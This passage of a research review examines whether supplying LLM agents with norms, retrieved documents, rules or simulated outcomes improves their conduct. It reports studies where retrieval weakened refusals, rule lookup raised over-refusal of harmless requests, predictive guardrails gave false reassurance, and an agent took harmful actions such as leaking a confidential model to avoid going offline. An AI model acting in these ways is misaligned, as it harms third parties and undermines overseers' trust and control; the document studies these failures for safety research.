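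NormPredictor is a better guide to what an automatic scaffold could do, because it had to identify the relevant norm itself. Given the picture and the goal, it wrote a description and a suggested norm. It named the right norm in 67.3% of scenes, and Gemini's compliance rose to 50.2%. When Zhao and colleagues hid the picture from NormPredictor but not from Gemini, compliance fell to 36.7%, and the share of trials that also reached the goal fell from 46.0% to 15.8%. Cues that don't fit the scene can evidently interfere with Gemini's performance. The 50.2% figure may also overstate how well the method would work on new tasks, because NormPredictor had trained on images of the same eleven tasks.

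### What remains when the agent knows the rule

The three agents still broke the rule in 36.2% of trials when the prompt included it. The agents' values might explain these failures if a lack of information no longer does.

Zhao and colleagues used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to assign a main cause to each failed trial. As the cues became more explicit, failures to infer the norm fell from 47.3% of all trials to 32.8% and then 12.5%. Failures attributed to trade-offs between the goal and the norm rose from 6.8% to 18.0% and then 21.9%. Because these are shares of all trials, the rise isn't a side effect of fewer failures overall. One explanation is that agents face the trade-off only once they recognize the norm, since an agent that never notices a queue doesn't have to choose between waiting and finishing quickly.

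The trade-off label covers both agents that broke the norm to reach the goal and agents that obeyed the norm but failed at the goal, so the 21.9% may not all be cases of underweighted facts. With the rule stated, agents followed the norm in 63.8% of trials and achieved both aims in 50.6%, so they obeyed the norm but missed the goal in 13.2%. The share of all trials in which agents broke the norm to reach the goal is therefore between 8.7%, if all of that 13.2% carries the trade-off label, and 21.9%, if none of it does.

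An agent may break a norm without preferring to. With the rule stated, agents turned off the running tap in only 53.3% of trials, though they had nothing obvious to gain by leaving it on. Road crossing barely improved, from 37.3% without a cue to 38.7% with the rule. An agent willing to use the crosswalk may still fail to plan a route through it, or may stop once it reaches the bin. Queueing was slightly worse with the explicit rule (32.0%) than with the broad reminder (35.3%), which also looks more like a planning problem than a deliberate choice.

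GPT-4o-mini's labels are rough. One author checked 120 of them and agreed with 97 (80.8%), but could see GPT-4o-mini's answers while checking. GPT-4o-mini also had to judge what an agent had noticed partly from what the agent wrote, so it could have labeled an agent that noticed the norm and silently ignored it as one that never inferred it. Some failures counted as inattention could therefore reflect a lack of concern for the norm.

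NormAct is also a mild test of values. An agent gives up almost nothing by putting a mop back, so even a small weight on the norm should be enough to make it comply. The scene descriptions therefore show that attention was the main obstacle when good conduct required little sacrifice. They don't show how the same models would act if following the norm meant giving up something they were trying hard to get.

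### Prompting a model to list the people affected

NormAct's descriptions came from people or from a separate model. It takes less work to have the wrapped model write its own. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) uses a five-part prompt that has a model identify who is deciding, list everyone with a stake, follow the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, state what remains uncertain, and only then decide. The prompt was tested on 100 dilemmas from *DailyDilemmas* (2024), a collection of everyday problems such as whether a guest should eat a dish they dislike to avoid hurting a friend's feelings.

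Four models named at most one affected party in 14.6–30.6% of responses when given the usual prompt to think step by step, and mentioned no uncertainty in 50.0–72.3%. With the five-part prompt, the first rate fell to 0–1.2% and the second to 0.8–24.5%.

Asking a model to list people naturally leads it to name more of them, so the controls matter more than the headline numbers. Cooper and Velásquez compared their five-part prompt with a plainer one that asked for detail, several perspectives and some discussion of uncertainty, and allowed a similar amount of text. The plainer prompt removed most of both problems, with at most 3% of its responses naming one party or fewer and at most 14% mentioning no uncertainty. The five-part prompt still led three of the four models to name clearly more people. For uncertainty, it had a large advantage on only two models, GPT-5.4-nano and Claude Sonnet 4.6,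 and Grok 4.1 expressed less uncertainty than with the plainer prompt.

Length also explains part of the effect. Most of the models wrote several times as much with the five-part prompt as with the step-by-step one. After a statistical adjustment for length, the gains disappeared for both Claude models but not for GPT-5.4-nano or Grok. Cooper and Velásquez also removed the five instructions one at a time on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without the instruction to list stakeholders, the model named fewer people, and without the instruction on uncertainty, it hedged far less. Neither removal had much effect on the other measures. Each instruction seems to produce roughly the content it specifies.

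The baseline may also be unstable. When Cooper and Velásquez reran the step-by-step prompt on GPT-5.4-nano a day later, neither problem appeared in a sample of 30 dilemmas. They suspect the provider had updated the model.

All these figures describe the reasoning text, so they don't show that any model decided differently or acted better. Cooper and Velásquez ran one test of conduct, in which agents had opportunities to blackmail an executive or leak files to a competitor. No agent took a harmful action in any of the 48 runs, with either prompt, so the test could not show an improvement, and the effect of the five-part prompt on conduct is unknown. The privacy experiments described earlier give some reason for hope, since models that wrote out and judged each flow of information before acting leaked much less.

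A list the model writes itself also can't supply a missing fact. In one dilemma, a project manager's crucial team member falls seriously ill. The five-part prompt raised the number of parties from one to six, and the model invented the name Maya for the ill colleague. Filling in likely details may help a model consider customers and co-workers. But for Priya's meeting, a model can only guess that someone on the list might be a client unless it has the company directory.

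In *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025) gave 12 open models moral scenarios and compared their verdicts with reference labels. Prompts that imposed a moral structure improved accuracy. Two of the best were reasoning from first principles and a combination of a theory of human values with care ethics, which stresses empathy and responsibility within relationships. These verdicts are closer to decisions, but they concern what someone else should do, so they don't measure the models' own conduct. A prompt that tells a model to reason from care ethics also supplies a moral outlook, so its success is weak evidence about the effect of information alone.

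### When retrieval weakens safety behaviour

Yu and colleagues found that adding text can make a model less safe, whereas the worst result so far has been that it made little difference. They tested five models, four small open ones and GPT-4o-mini, first on their own and then as agents that could search Wikipedia or the web. Of 200 unsafe requests, GPT-4o-mini refused 96% on its own and 85% with Wikipedia. Gemma3-4B's refusals fell from 98% to 79%. On questions that invite stereotypes, Gemma's refusals fell from 96% to 52%, lower than the 75% for a version of Gemma modified to disable its refusals.

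In further tests on a Llama model, a single retrieved document caused most of the change, and switching to the carefully tuned search didn't restore safety. Yu and colleagues measured how accurately the search found documents but didn't test whether the documents were true, so this result doesn't show that accurate text reduces safety. Adding safety instructions restored some of the refusals. The gap in refusals between the model alone and the agent was smaller in larger models, but Gemma with 27 billion parameters still refused 91% of harmful web tasks on its own and 70% as an agent. Responses to harmless prompts were no less safe with web access.

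Some of this decline may not be a real loss. For example, when asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence, an agent that answers from Wikipedia may emphasise female victims. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this emphasis is statistically supported but count it as a possible source of bias. They also suggest that instructing the agents to retrieve and answer may have encouraged them to finish the task instead of considering whether to refuse. If so, the scaffold's procedure, rather than the documents, caused part of the decline.

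An and colleagues put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models, with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the passages, although only 5.3% of the retrieved sets contained a harmful answer. When the documents were safe, Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time, compared with 0.3% without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In some cases the model used harmless text for a harmful purpose, for example by turning a passage on how police track vehicles with GPS into advice on evading pursuit. In others it gave dangerous information from its own knowledge that it had withheld when answering without documents.

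A later test suggests that the effect of safe documents depends heavily on the model. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) gave five open models harmful questions with no documents, with a document that contained the answer, with documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, or with unrelated documents. Documents containing the answer made all five models less safe. With documents on the same topic that lacked the answer, Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B were about as safe as with no documents, or safer, while Phi-4 was slightly less safe and Qwen-2.5-7B clearly less safe. The models were safest with unrelated documents, partly because they replied that the documents didn't contain the answer.

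The 2025 finding therefore held in some later tests but not all. It is still unclear whether it holds for the strongest current models. The commercial models in the two earlier papers are now old, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested no commercial models because their questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

Where safe documents do have this effect, they are a problem for the information reply. New text can change only the probabilities in the decision rule given earlier, and a passage about police trackers gives a model no better reason to help someone escape the police. If the model refuses without the passage and helps with it, the text may have distracted it from the harm or changed how much weight it gives the harm. An and colleagues suspect that a request to summarise sources leads the model to put helpfulness ahead of safety. If a model's values are whatever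 weights its actions reveal, the scaffold would then have changed them for the length of that prompt without changing any parameter.

### Whether a retrieved rule is a fact or an instruction

The assistant can read the company's rule on health information as a fact about what people at the company expect, which makes it more likely that Tom would object to the candid message. It can also read the rule as an instruction that forbids the message. NormBank's labels do not clearly separate these two readings. Ziems and colleagues define "expected" behaviour as behaviour that duty requires or that people think very likely, and they asked annotators to describe social life without judging it morally.

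An instruction can change what an assistant does when a fact does not. The assistant with a weight of 0.1 on harm to Tom sends the candid message even if it knows that an outsider is on the list, because sending is worth 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.6 to it. If the scaffold retrieves a rule against the message, and the assistant assigns a penalty *c* to breaking a rule, sending is worth 0.6 − *c*, and the assistant holds back if *c* is above 0.6. It then protects Tom without caring about him any more than before. Whether a concern for rules as such amounts to moral concern is a separate question. If *c* is zero, the assistant can understand the rule perfectly and still send the message.

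A retrieved rule doesn't give a model the motive to follow it. The model must already give some weight to the wishes of the person affected, if it reads the rule as a fact about what that person would likely object to, or to compliance, if it reads the rule as an instruction. Developers train most assistants to follow instructions, which may be why stating a rule often works even on models with little concern for the people it protects. But an experiment that only adds a rule can't show whether the model followed it out of concern for those people or because it was an instruction.

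An instruction can make a model safer even when it contains almost no information. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, added a simple reminder not to answer questions that violate regulations, and the average safety scores of three Qwen3 models rose by 12 to 15 percentage points. They then let the models look up rules from a document with 107 entries. With no further training, Qwen3-14B's safety score rose from 73.8% to 97.7%, but its refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded sensitive also rose, from 5.9% to 28.4%. When the rules or their headings were always in the prompt, models often matched harmless requests to prohibitions that didn't apply. By contrast, the plain privacy instruction in the PrivacyFlow tests did very little, perhaps because refusing a request is easier than working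 out who will read an email.

A model that complies readily will also follow bad rules. Suppose an assistant has *w* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.7, and knows that an outsider is on the list. With no rule, sending is worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, so the assistant holds back to protect Tom. Then the search returns an outdated policy requiring a full explanation for every change to a meeting. Holding back now breaks a rule and is worth −0.7, so the assistant sends the message.

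## Simulated outcomes and what they add

A retrieved rule reaches the assistant before it has proposed anything, and whoever wrote the rule knew nothing about Tom or Thursday's review. A simulated outcome comes after the assistant proposes an action and is specific to that action and situation. If the assistant could find out what the candid message would lead to before sending it, it might not need a rule. But in most current designs the assistant's own model writes the prediction, so it is unclear whether the prediction gives the assistant any new information.

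### Lookahead as an algorithm

Researchers call this kind of planning lookahead. One step of it looks like this:

```
candidates = propose K actions, given the task and the history
for each action a in candidates:
    note[a]  = predict what would happen after a
    score[a] = rate a, given the task, the history and note[a]
take the action with the highest score
```

The prediction plays the part of P in the decision rule given earlier, and the rating plays the part of U.

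The most common version is WebDreamer, a method for agents that use websites, described in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Many actions on websites, such as placing an order, are hard to undo, so an agent can't try them all. In WebDreamer, GPT-4o proposes actions, describes how the page would change after each, and rates the result as 1 if the task would be complete, 0.5 if it would be on track and 0 if the action looks wrong. On 100 tasks on real websites, the success rate rose from 26.0% without lookahead to 37.0% with it. On two other sets of tasks, it rose from 17.6% to 23.6% and from 20.2% to 25.0%.

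WebDreamer's score measures only progress on the user's task, so a predicted harm to someone else would lower it only if the model treated that harm as a failure of the task.

Gu and colleagues credited the gain to the predictions, because most of it disappeared when the scorer rated the actions without them. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) makes that explanation less certain. It found that leading models of the time could use accurate predictions but were bad at making them. Given an action and two similar pages, four models correctly chose which page would follow 54.75% of the time on average, barely better than guessing. Yet when GPT-4o saw the true result of each of ten candidate actions, it picked the right action 73% of the time, up from 53%.

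The circularity objection also applies here, because a model's own prediction adds no outside information. Self-simulation can therefore help only an agent that isn't using facts it already has.

### Changing only the prediction

When Gu and colleagues removed the predictions, they also removed text about each action, which might help even if the prediction in it is worthless. To separate the two effects, Chen and Chen (2026) kept a WebDreamer-style planner fixed and changed only the note that the scorer read about each action (*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*). Some notes were placebos that looked like predictions but contained no useful forecast.

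The experiment used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks such as putting a clean mug in a coffee machine. It drew 1,590 decisions from 267 games. Each decision offered four actions, one of which was always impossible at that moment, such as taking an object from a cupboard the agent had already left. Planning software with access to the location of every object calculated how many steps would remain after each action, so every decision had a known right answer. Choosing at random would have been right about 26% of the time.

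Three open models each wrote its own notes and scored the actions. The first row of the table shows how often they chose correctly without notes, and the other rows show the change from that rate in percentage points.

| Note on each action | Llama-8B | Qwen-27B | Gemma-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text of the same length | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
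| The model's own prediction | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| The model's prediction for a different action | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true outcome | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| The true outcome, with newly seen objects hidden | +7.2 | +2.6 | +2.5 |

The models evidently read the notes, since their choices got clearly worse when predictions were attached to the wrong actions and better when the notes gave the true outcomes. The models' own predictions still made almost no difference to their choices.

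The figures for true outcomes overstate what a scaffold could achieve. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to look somewhere new, and the true outcome included what the model would find there. A real assistant can't know what is in a drawer before opening it. In the last row, the outcomes leave out such discoveries and cover only whether and how the action would work, so that row is a fairer estimate of what a good simulator could add.

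Whether an action would work was also the part of the prediction that mattered most. Llama-8B described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding, compared with 25% for Qwen-27B and 27% for Gemma-31B. When Chen and Chen corrected only this part of the models' own predictions, accuracy rose by 5.2 points for Llama-8B and by just over 2 for the others. The larger models' predictions were often right, but mostly in decisions where the model didn't need them. Qwen-27B correctly predicted failure in 83.6% of the decisions where it had already ranked the impossible action last, and in only 62.3% of the rest.

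Predictions from another model helped when that model had more knowledge than the model receiving them. Llama-8B's accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it was given Qwen-27B's predictions. The same predictions did not change the accuracy of Gemma-31B, which already had about as much knowledge as Qwen-27B. Llama-8B's predictions lowered the accuracy of both larger models by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

### When a model predicts what it hopes for

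In one of these decisions, Llama-8B had to find a CD and look at it under a desk lamp. It was standing at a garbage can and had just seen the CD there. Without notes, it scored the best action, taking the CD, at 7.34 out of 9. It scored going to the garbage can at 6.82, although that move was pointless because it was already there. It then predicted that if it went to the garbage can, it would arrive and find the CD. The score for the pointless move rose to 7.47, and Llama-8B chose it. The true outcome, "Nothing happens", would have lowered the score to 5.04.

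Chen and Chen describe this as narrating the outcome the agent hopes for. If a model's predictions lean towards its goal, a flawed goal could affect the prediction as well as the score. This is an inference, because the study measured success at household tasks, not ethics.

Suppose Priya's assistant weights harm to Tom at *w* = 0.5, and the client is on the list, so the candid message is certain to expose Tom. If the assistant predicts this correctly, it values the message at 1 − 4 × 0.5 = −1 and doesn't send it. But if its wish to give Priya a full explanation leads it to put the probability of exposure at 0.4, it values the message at 1 − 0.4 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and sends it. It then acts like a fully informed assistant with a weight of 0.2, although its own weight of 0.5 would have protected Tom if it had predicted correctly.

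A preview from the mail system listing the recipients would correct this error, which an observer could easily mistake for indifference to Tom. In this case the scaffold can improve conduct by supplying information and leaving the model's values unchanged, provided that the correction comes from outside the model. Asking the model to simulate the outcome more carefully might only produce a longer version of the same hopeful prediction.

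A simpler explanation for the garbage can, however, is that models may have learned to describe actions as working, whether or not success would serve their goals. Llama-8B predicted success for all 209 impossible moves to a place where it already stood, and Gemma-31B did so for 98% of them. One could test this explanation by giving a model the same impossible action under two tasks, only one of which would benefit from the action's success, but Chen and Chen didn't run that comparison.

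### Why wrong predictions helped over whole games

Self-simulation did much better when the models played whole games. Qwen-27B played 134 new games of up to 40 steps each, proposing its own actions at every step. It won 109 games (81.3%) when it scored its proposals without notes, 121 (90.3%) with its own predictions, and 119 (88.8%) with true outcomes. The predictions helped about as much as the true outcomes, even though most were wrong. When Qwen-27B followed a prediction about where to find an object it needed, the object was there 32% of the time.

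Much of the benefit seems to have come from reminders of what the model had already seen. In one game, Qwen-27B had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, then searched them all again and ran out of steps. With predictions, it looked in more plausible places and finished in 16 steps. Its prediction for a place it had already visited tended to repeat what it had seen there, which made a second visit less attractive.

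Chen and Chen tested this by replacing the prediction with a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the destination. Qwen-27B won 87.3% of games with this note, which recovered 6.0 points of the 9.0-point gain. A note on the purpose of each action recovered 5.2 points. Each note had to describe the right action, though, because Qwen-27B won only 76.1% of games when Chen and Chen shuffled the predictions.

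The results for Gemma-31B are less encouraging. Its own predictions raised its success rate from 70.9% to 76.9%, but it won 77.6% of games when it skipped scoring and took its first choice, so self-simulation only made up for what scoring had lost. Both models played each set of games once, so differences of a few games could easily be chance.

The reminder effect supports a modest form of the information reply. By the time the assistant drafts its message, Tom's request to tell nobody may be many pages back in its prompt. Repeating the request in a note beside the candid draft could make the assistant use a fact it already has. A plain search of the mailbox could produce this note without predicting anything.

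### Giving agents an accurate simulator

The scaffold decided when to simulate in Chen and Chen's experiments, but Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agent in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*. They tested nine models, all able to process images, on four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, finding a location, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes onto targets. Before acting, an agent could try an action in an exact copy of the environment, so the simulated outcomes were accurate.

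Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in 20.8% of tasks and the smallest Qwen model in 6.6%. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in 99.6%, but its average success fell from 35% without the simulator to 27% with it. Average success fell for six of the nine models, stayed the same for one, and rose by one or two points for GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5 improved more on the frozen lake, from 77% to 89%.

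Qian and colleagues also gave the models questions about pictures, along with a video generator that could show how a scene would look after a change. GPT-5 never used it, and no model's average accuracy changed by more than a point. The generator was less accurate than the copied environments, so these results are weaker evidence of how models handle good predictions.

Failures often came from how the agents used the simulator's answers. Some tried one action after another in the simulator without making progress in the real task. Others misread the result or stuck with their original belief despite it. Agents also tended to ask the simulator to confirm a single guess instead of comparing several. On the picture questions, an unclear request could return a plausible image that supported a wrong guess. Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, though hard tasks may have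 caused both the extra calls and the failures.

When the instructions required agents to simulate before acting, average success fell on all four kinds of task, and fell further than when simulation was optional. This seems to conflict with Chen and Chen's finding that true outcomes help. The main difference may be that Chen and Chen's scaffold simulated every candidate action and placed each result beside its action, while Qian and colleagues' agents had to choose what to simulate and keep track of real and imagined events in one long history. The models are also at least a generation old. Newer models may handle a simulator better, since only the two GPT-5 models gained on average.

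### Simulating harm before an agent acts

All these studies measured whether agents completed tasks. Other researchers have tried to use simulation to prevent harm, and their designs differ in which model makes the prediction. In *Self-Alignment of Large Language Models via Monopolylogue-based Social Scene Simulation* (2024), a single model invents the people its answer would affect and plays all of them while one character carries out the answer step by step. It then summarises the consequences and revises the answer. *Social World Models* (2025) uses one model to predict how others would interpret and respond to an action and another to revise the action. Chen and Chen's evidence suggests that the first design is more likely to make a model consider people it had neglected than to give it new information about them.

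In *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a second model, Qwen3-Max, supervised a GPT-4o agent operating a computer. Before each action, Qwen3-Max predicted the immediate effect and the longer-term consequences and compared them with written safety policies. It might predict, for example, that changing the computer's version of Python to get one project running would break other programs that relied on the old version. If the predicted risk was too high, the agent received an explanation and had to revise its action and plan. The share of tasks in which the agent complied with the policies rose from 87.0% to 99.0% on one benchmark and from 54.8% to 97.6% on another. Task success also rose.

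Much of this improvement came from the policies. Adding them to the agent's prompt, with no other change, raised compliance to 92.0% on the first benchmark and 89.3% on the second, which accounts for 5 of the 12 points gained on the first and 34.5 of the 42.8 on the second. The second benchmark also tests whether agents obey instructions that attackers have hidden in web pages, so a guard can do well there by recognising such instructions, without predicting who would be hurt. The results also depended on the quality of the predictor, with other predictors raising compliance on the first benchmark to between 92% and 98%.

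The most careful test of this approach had less favourable results. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for a prediction but were free to ignore it, and agents whose actions a predictor could block. The same model normally both acted and predicted. The table shows results for office-style work. The safety score, from 0 to 100, measures how well the agent kept to limits on tools, files and information sharing.

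| Model | Safety, no prediction | Safety, optional advice | Safety, binding check | Task completion, no prediction → binding check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

Advice made two models slightly safer and two slightly less safe. The binding check improved every safety score but used about six times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models process). In simulated household tasks, even the binding check had mixed results. The share of tasks Gemini completed safely rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, while GLM's fell from 28.3% to 21.2%.

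The information reply does not easily explain this pattern. Advice gives the model information and leaves the choice to it, whereas a binding check also takes some choices away. In the office work, agents that asked for advice changed what they did next 88% to 95% of the time, but at most 20% of the recorded corrections turned an unsafe action into a safe one.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues then altered the predictions behind the binding check. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the safety score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered task completion from 82.4 to 71.9. The check still used the original verdict on whether each action was risky, so this shows only that the agent could stay safe without a useful explanation. Reversing the verdicts as well, so that the check blocked actions it had judged safe, raised the safety score to 90.1 but lowered completion to 13.7.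 An agent that gets almost nothing done has few opportunities to break a rule, so any claim that simulation makes an agent safer needs a measure of how much work the agent still completes.

Replacing the models' predictions with real results, obtained by running each proposed action in an isolated copy of the system, raised Gemini's safety score from 72.2 to 82.4 and its completion from 88.2 to 89.7. Qwen and GLM were about as safe with real results as with their own predictions, and Qwen completed less. Testing one action can't show what the agent will do next, which may be why real results didn't help more.

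Predictions can also give false reassurance. In one run, an agent asked for a forecast before filing a compliance report. The forecast showed no risk, the agent filed the report, and the evaluator recorded a breach of an access rule in that run. In a household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor first blocked the action and recommended switching off the strip, but the strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor lowered its risk estimate to 0.45, below the blocking threshold of 0.7, and the agent poured. One reason the predictor gave was that "the action is the core task primitive", meaning that the task required it. That requirement doesn't change how dangerous pouring is, so the goal seems to have influenced the prediction, though a single case can't show how common that is.

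A correct prediction of harm may not change what an agent does. *SEAM* (2026) tested computer-use agents and found that they carried out 18% to 51% of the harmful actions they had the opportunity to take. In 81% to 89% of the cases where they did harm, they said to stop when asked separately about the same pages. In 98.8% of the harmful runs where the model didn't reason in writing first, it never mentioned the fact about a person that made the action harmful. A reminder beside the action might help in those runs, but it would help less with an agent that wrote that it had found a potential safety issue and then confirmed the action anyway.

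### What makes a simulation new information

A theorem in *General agents contain world models*, by Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), helps explain why a capable model gains so little from its own predictions. They consider agents that can reliably achieve goals made up of several steps, and prove that such an agent's choices already encode a model of how its environment responds to actions. If P is the true probability of some result of an action, P̂ the probability recovered from the agent's choices, *n* the number of steps in the goals it can handle, and δ the largest fraction by which its success rate falls short of the best possible, then:

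```
| P̂ − P |  ≤  √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

An agent that is already good at its task has therefore learned much of the information an accurate simulator of that task would provide. But the bound is loose for rare events, relative to their probability. With δ = 0 and *n* = 51, the error is at most 0.1 for a result with a probability of 0.5. For a result with a probability of 0.01, the error can be almost 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent could treat a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening as impossible. The theorem also covers only results that matter to the goals the agent is good at achieving. An assistant could be excellent at rescheduling meetings without having learned how news of an illness spreads through a client's firm. Richens and colleagues also assume a fixed environment that the agent can observe completely. An office doesn't meet those conditions,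 so the theorem can only suggest where an assistant's knowledge is likely to be thin.

A simulation could add the most information about rare harms and side effects, but the assistant's own predictions are least trustworthy there. A second model improves on those predictions only if it has learned something the first hasn't. Qwen-27B improved on Llama-8B's predictions but not on Gemma-31B's. Real records and test runs are safer sources because they don't depend on what any model has learned.

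A simulation must also contain the fact on which the choice depends. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had each agent list what it needed to know before acting, and trained it on answers drawn from recorded attempts. Success was up to 6.3 points higher than when agents were trained to predict everything they would see next. The training changed the models' parameters, so the result isn't evidence about scaffolds, but a scaffold could have a model make the same kind of list before running a simulation.

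The assistant needs to know who would receive the candid message and what they would learn from it. It learns nothing by writing that everyone will appreciate the explanation, though writing that Tom asked for silence is a useful reminder. A test run of the mail system that returns every recipient's address and employer can show something the assistant didn't know, which is that the client would read about Tom's diagnosis. No test run can measure how much that would hurt Tom, so the assistant, or another model, still has to estimate the harm and decide how much it matters.

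## How accurate information can serve a flawed goal

A list of everyone who would read about Tom's illness helps an assistant that wants to protect him, but an assistant that wants to embarrass him can use the same list to make sure the client hears the news. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) set up a similar contrast with two small humanoid robots.

### One changed line of code

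The experiment imitated a shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One robot played the human, who didn't know which button was correct and started walking towards one of them. The other robot was her assistant and knew which button was correct. About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button.

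For each action, it predicted where both robots would end up. It inferred the human's target from the direction she was walking in, and assumed that she would go wherever it pointed and that the two robots would stop if they came within half a metre of each other. It then scored each robot's final position:

```
q_j = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 · (d_j − 0.25)))
```

Here d_j is the distance in metres between robot *j* and the wrong button. The score is about 0.08 at the wrong button and above 0.99 a metre away from it. One further line of code turned the two scores into a rating for the action, and Vanderelst and Winfield wrote three versions of that line:

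```
ethical robot:       q = q_human
competitive robot:   q = q_robot
aggressive robot:    q = −q_human
```

The assistant carried out the action with the highest *q*, provided that the highest and lowest ratings differed by more than 0.2.

The ethical robot pointed to the correct button when the human headed for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone. The competitive robot walked to the correct button itself and blocked her if she was going there too. The aggressive robot pointed her to the wrong button if she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was already heading for the wrong one.

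All three robots used the same prediction code, so they would have forecast the same outcomes in the same situation. A player who guesses at random wins half the time. If the robots always behaved as they did in the recorded runs, she would win every time with the ethical robot and never with the other two.

The experiment can't show how often a machine would acquire bad values, because it had only three runs of each situation and Vanderelst and Winfield set the robots' values by hand. They call the result "hardly surprising", because helping and harming someone require the same abilities. The robot's values were easy to change because its design kept them in one place. Vanderelst and Winfield's *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) describes the module that evaluates outcomes as representing the robot's ethics. A language model has no such module, and nobody can check its values by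 reading one line of code.

The three robots are also extreme cases, because none of them balances the human's outcome against its own. Suppose a robot with mixed motives rates actions by q_robot + *w* · q_human. The human is heading for the wrong button, which is one metre from the robot and two metres from the correct button. Walking to the correct button would raise the robot's own score from 0.9994 to almost 1, while pointing would raise the human's score from 0.08 to almost 1. Pointing is better for any *w* above about 0.0006, so even a robot with almost no concern for the human would use its knowledge to help her. The required weight is so small because the robot gains very little from winning under this formula, whereas the informed assistant in the message example needed a weight of 0.25.

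Vanderelst and Winfield grew more pessimistic between versions of the paper. Their 2016 preprint advocated ethical robots, along with laws to prevent misuse. By 2018 they doubted that anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical machines such as driverless cars, because an attacker who altered a few rules could turn the machine against people. Winfield wrote in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), a post on the website Robohub, that he had earlier thought the benefits outweighed the risks. A scaffold that predicts effects on people carries a similar risk even without an attacker if the model it wraps already has flawed values.

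### A model that had to find the facts

In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested how a language model behaves when a fact can serve either side of a decision. They define a goal-harm conflict as a situation where the model can preserve its assigned goal only by carrying out a harmful action. In one of their conflicts, the goal is to avoid going offline for ten minutes, and the harmful action is to send a company's confidential AI model to an unauthorized outsider.

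They paired each of 14 goals with each of 18 harms and wrote office scenarios for 94 of the 252 resulting conflicts. Each scenario had a mailbox of eight messages. Some explained what threatened the goal, how the harmful action would prevent it, and why the action was harmful, and gave the codes needed to carry it out. The rest concerned a harmless task and routine matters such as parking. The agent, an older open model called Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, could read mail, take an action or decline.

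Jaipersaud and Creager ran three versions of each scenario with the same goal, messages and tools. In the first, the prompt contained all eight messages and a note naming the harmful action as the only way to preserve the goal. The second left out the note, so the model had to work out which action would help. In the third, the model had to find and open the messages itself. Each version had 1,880 runs.

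| What the prompt contained | Harmful action | Refusal | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages and the note | 45.3% | 31% | 23% |
| All messages | 25.4% | 33% | 42% |
| No messages | 2.8% | 13% | 84% |

In the version where the model did the harm in only 2.8% of runs, it also refused least often, and in 84% of runs it did neither. The 2.8% alone could therefore give a misleading impression of restraint. In one of the runs with neither harm nor refusal, the model listed the inbox, opened a message about an internal contact, and closed the task on the grounds that no action was necessary. It never read the messages containing the information it needed to stay online.

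To separate restraint from failure to reach a decision, Jaipersaud and Creager split the harmful-action rate into the share of runs that ended in either harm or refusal, and the share of those runs that ended in harm:

```
all messages and the note:   0.768 × 0.590 = 0.453
all messages:                0.585 × 0.434 = 0.254
no messages:                 0.158 × 0.176 = 0.028
```

When the model had to open the messages itself, it reached a decision in fewer runs, and that drop alone would have cut the harmful-action rate from 25.4% to 6.9%. The harmful share of decided runs also fell, from 43.4% to 17.6%. This might reflect some restraint, but the two percentages cover different mixes of conflicts because the model reached no decision at all in 25 of the 94. The drop in decided runs would probably hold for other goals and harms, but the drop in the harmful share might not.

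The difference between the last two rows of the table matters most for the information reply, because it shows the effect of opening the relevant messages for the model, as a retrieval step does. Opening them made harmful actions nine times as common, even though the messages included the fact that made the action harmful. It also raised refusals from 13% to 33%, but the extra refusals did little to protect anyone, because a model that gives up halfway through the mailbox doesn't send the confidential files either.

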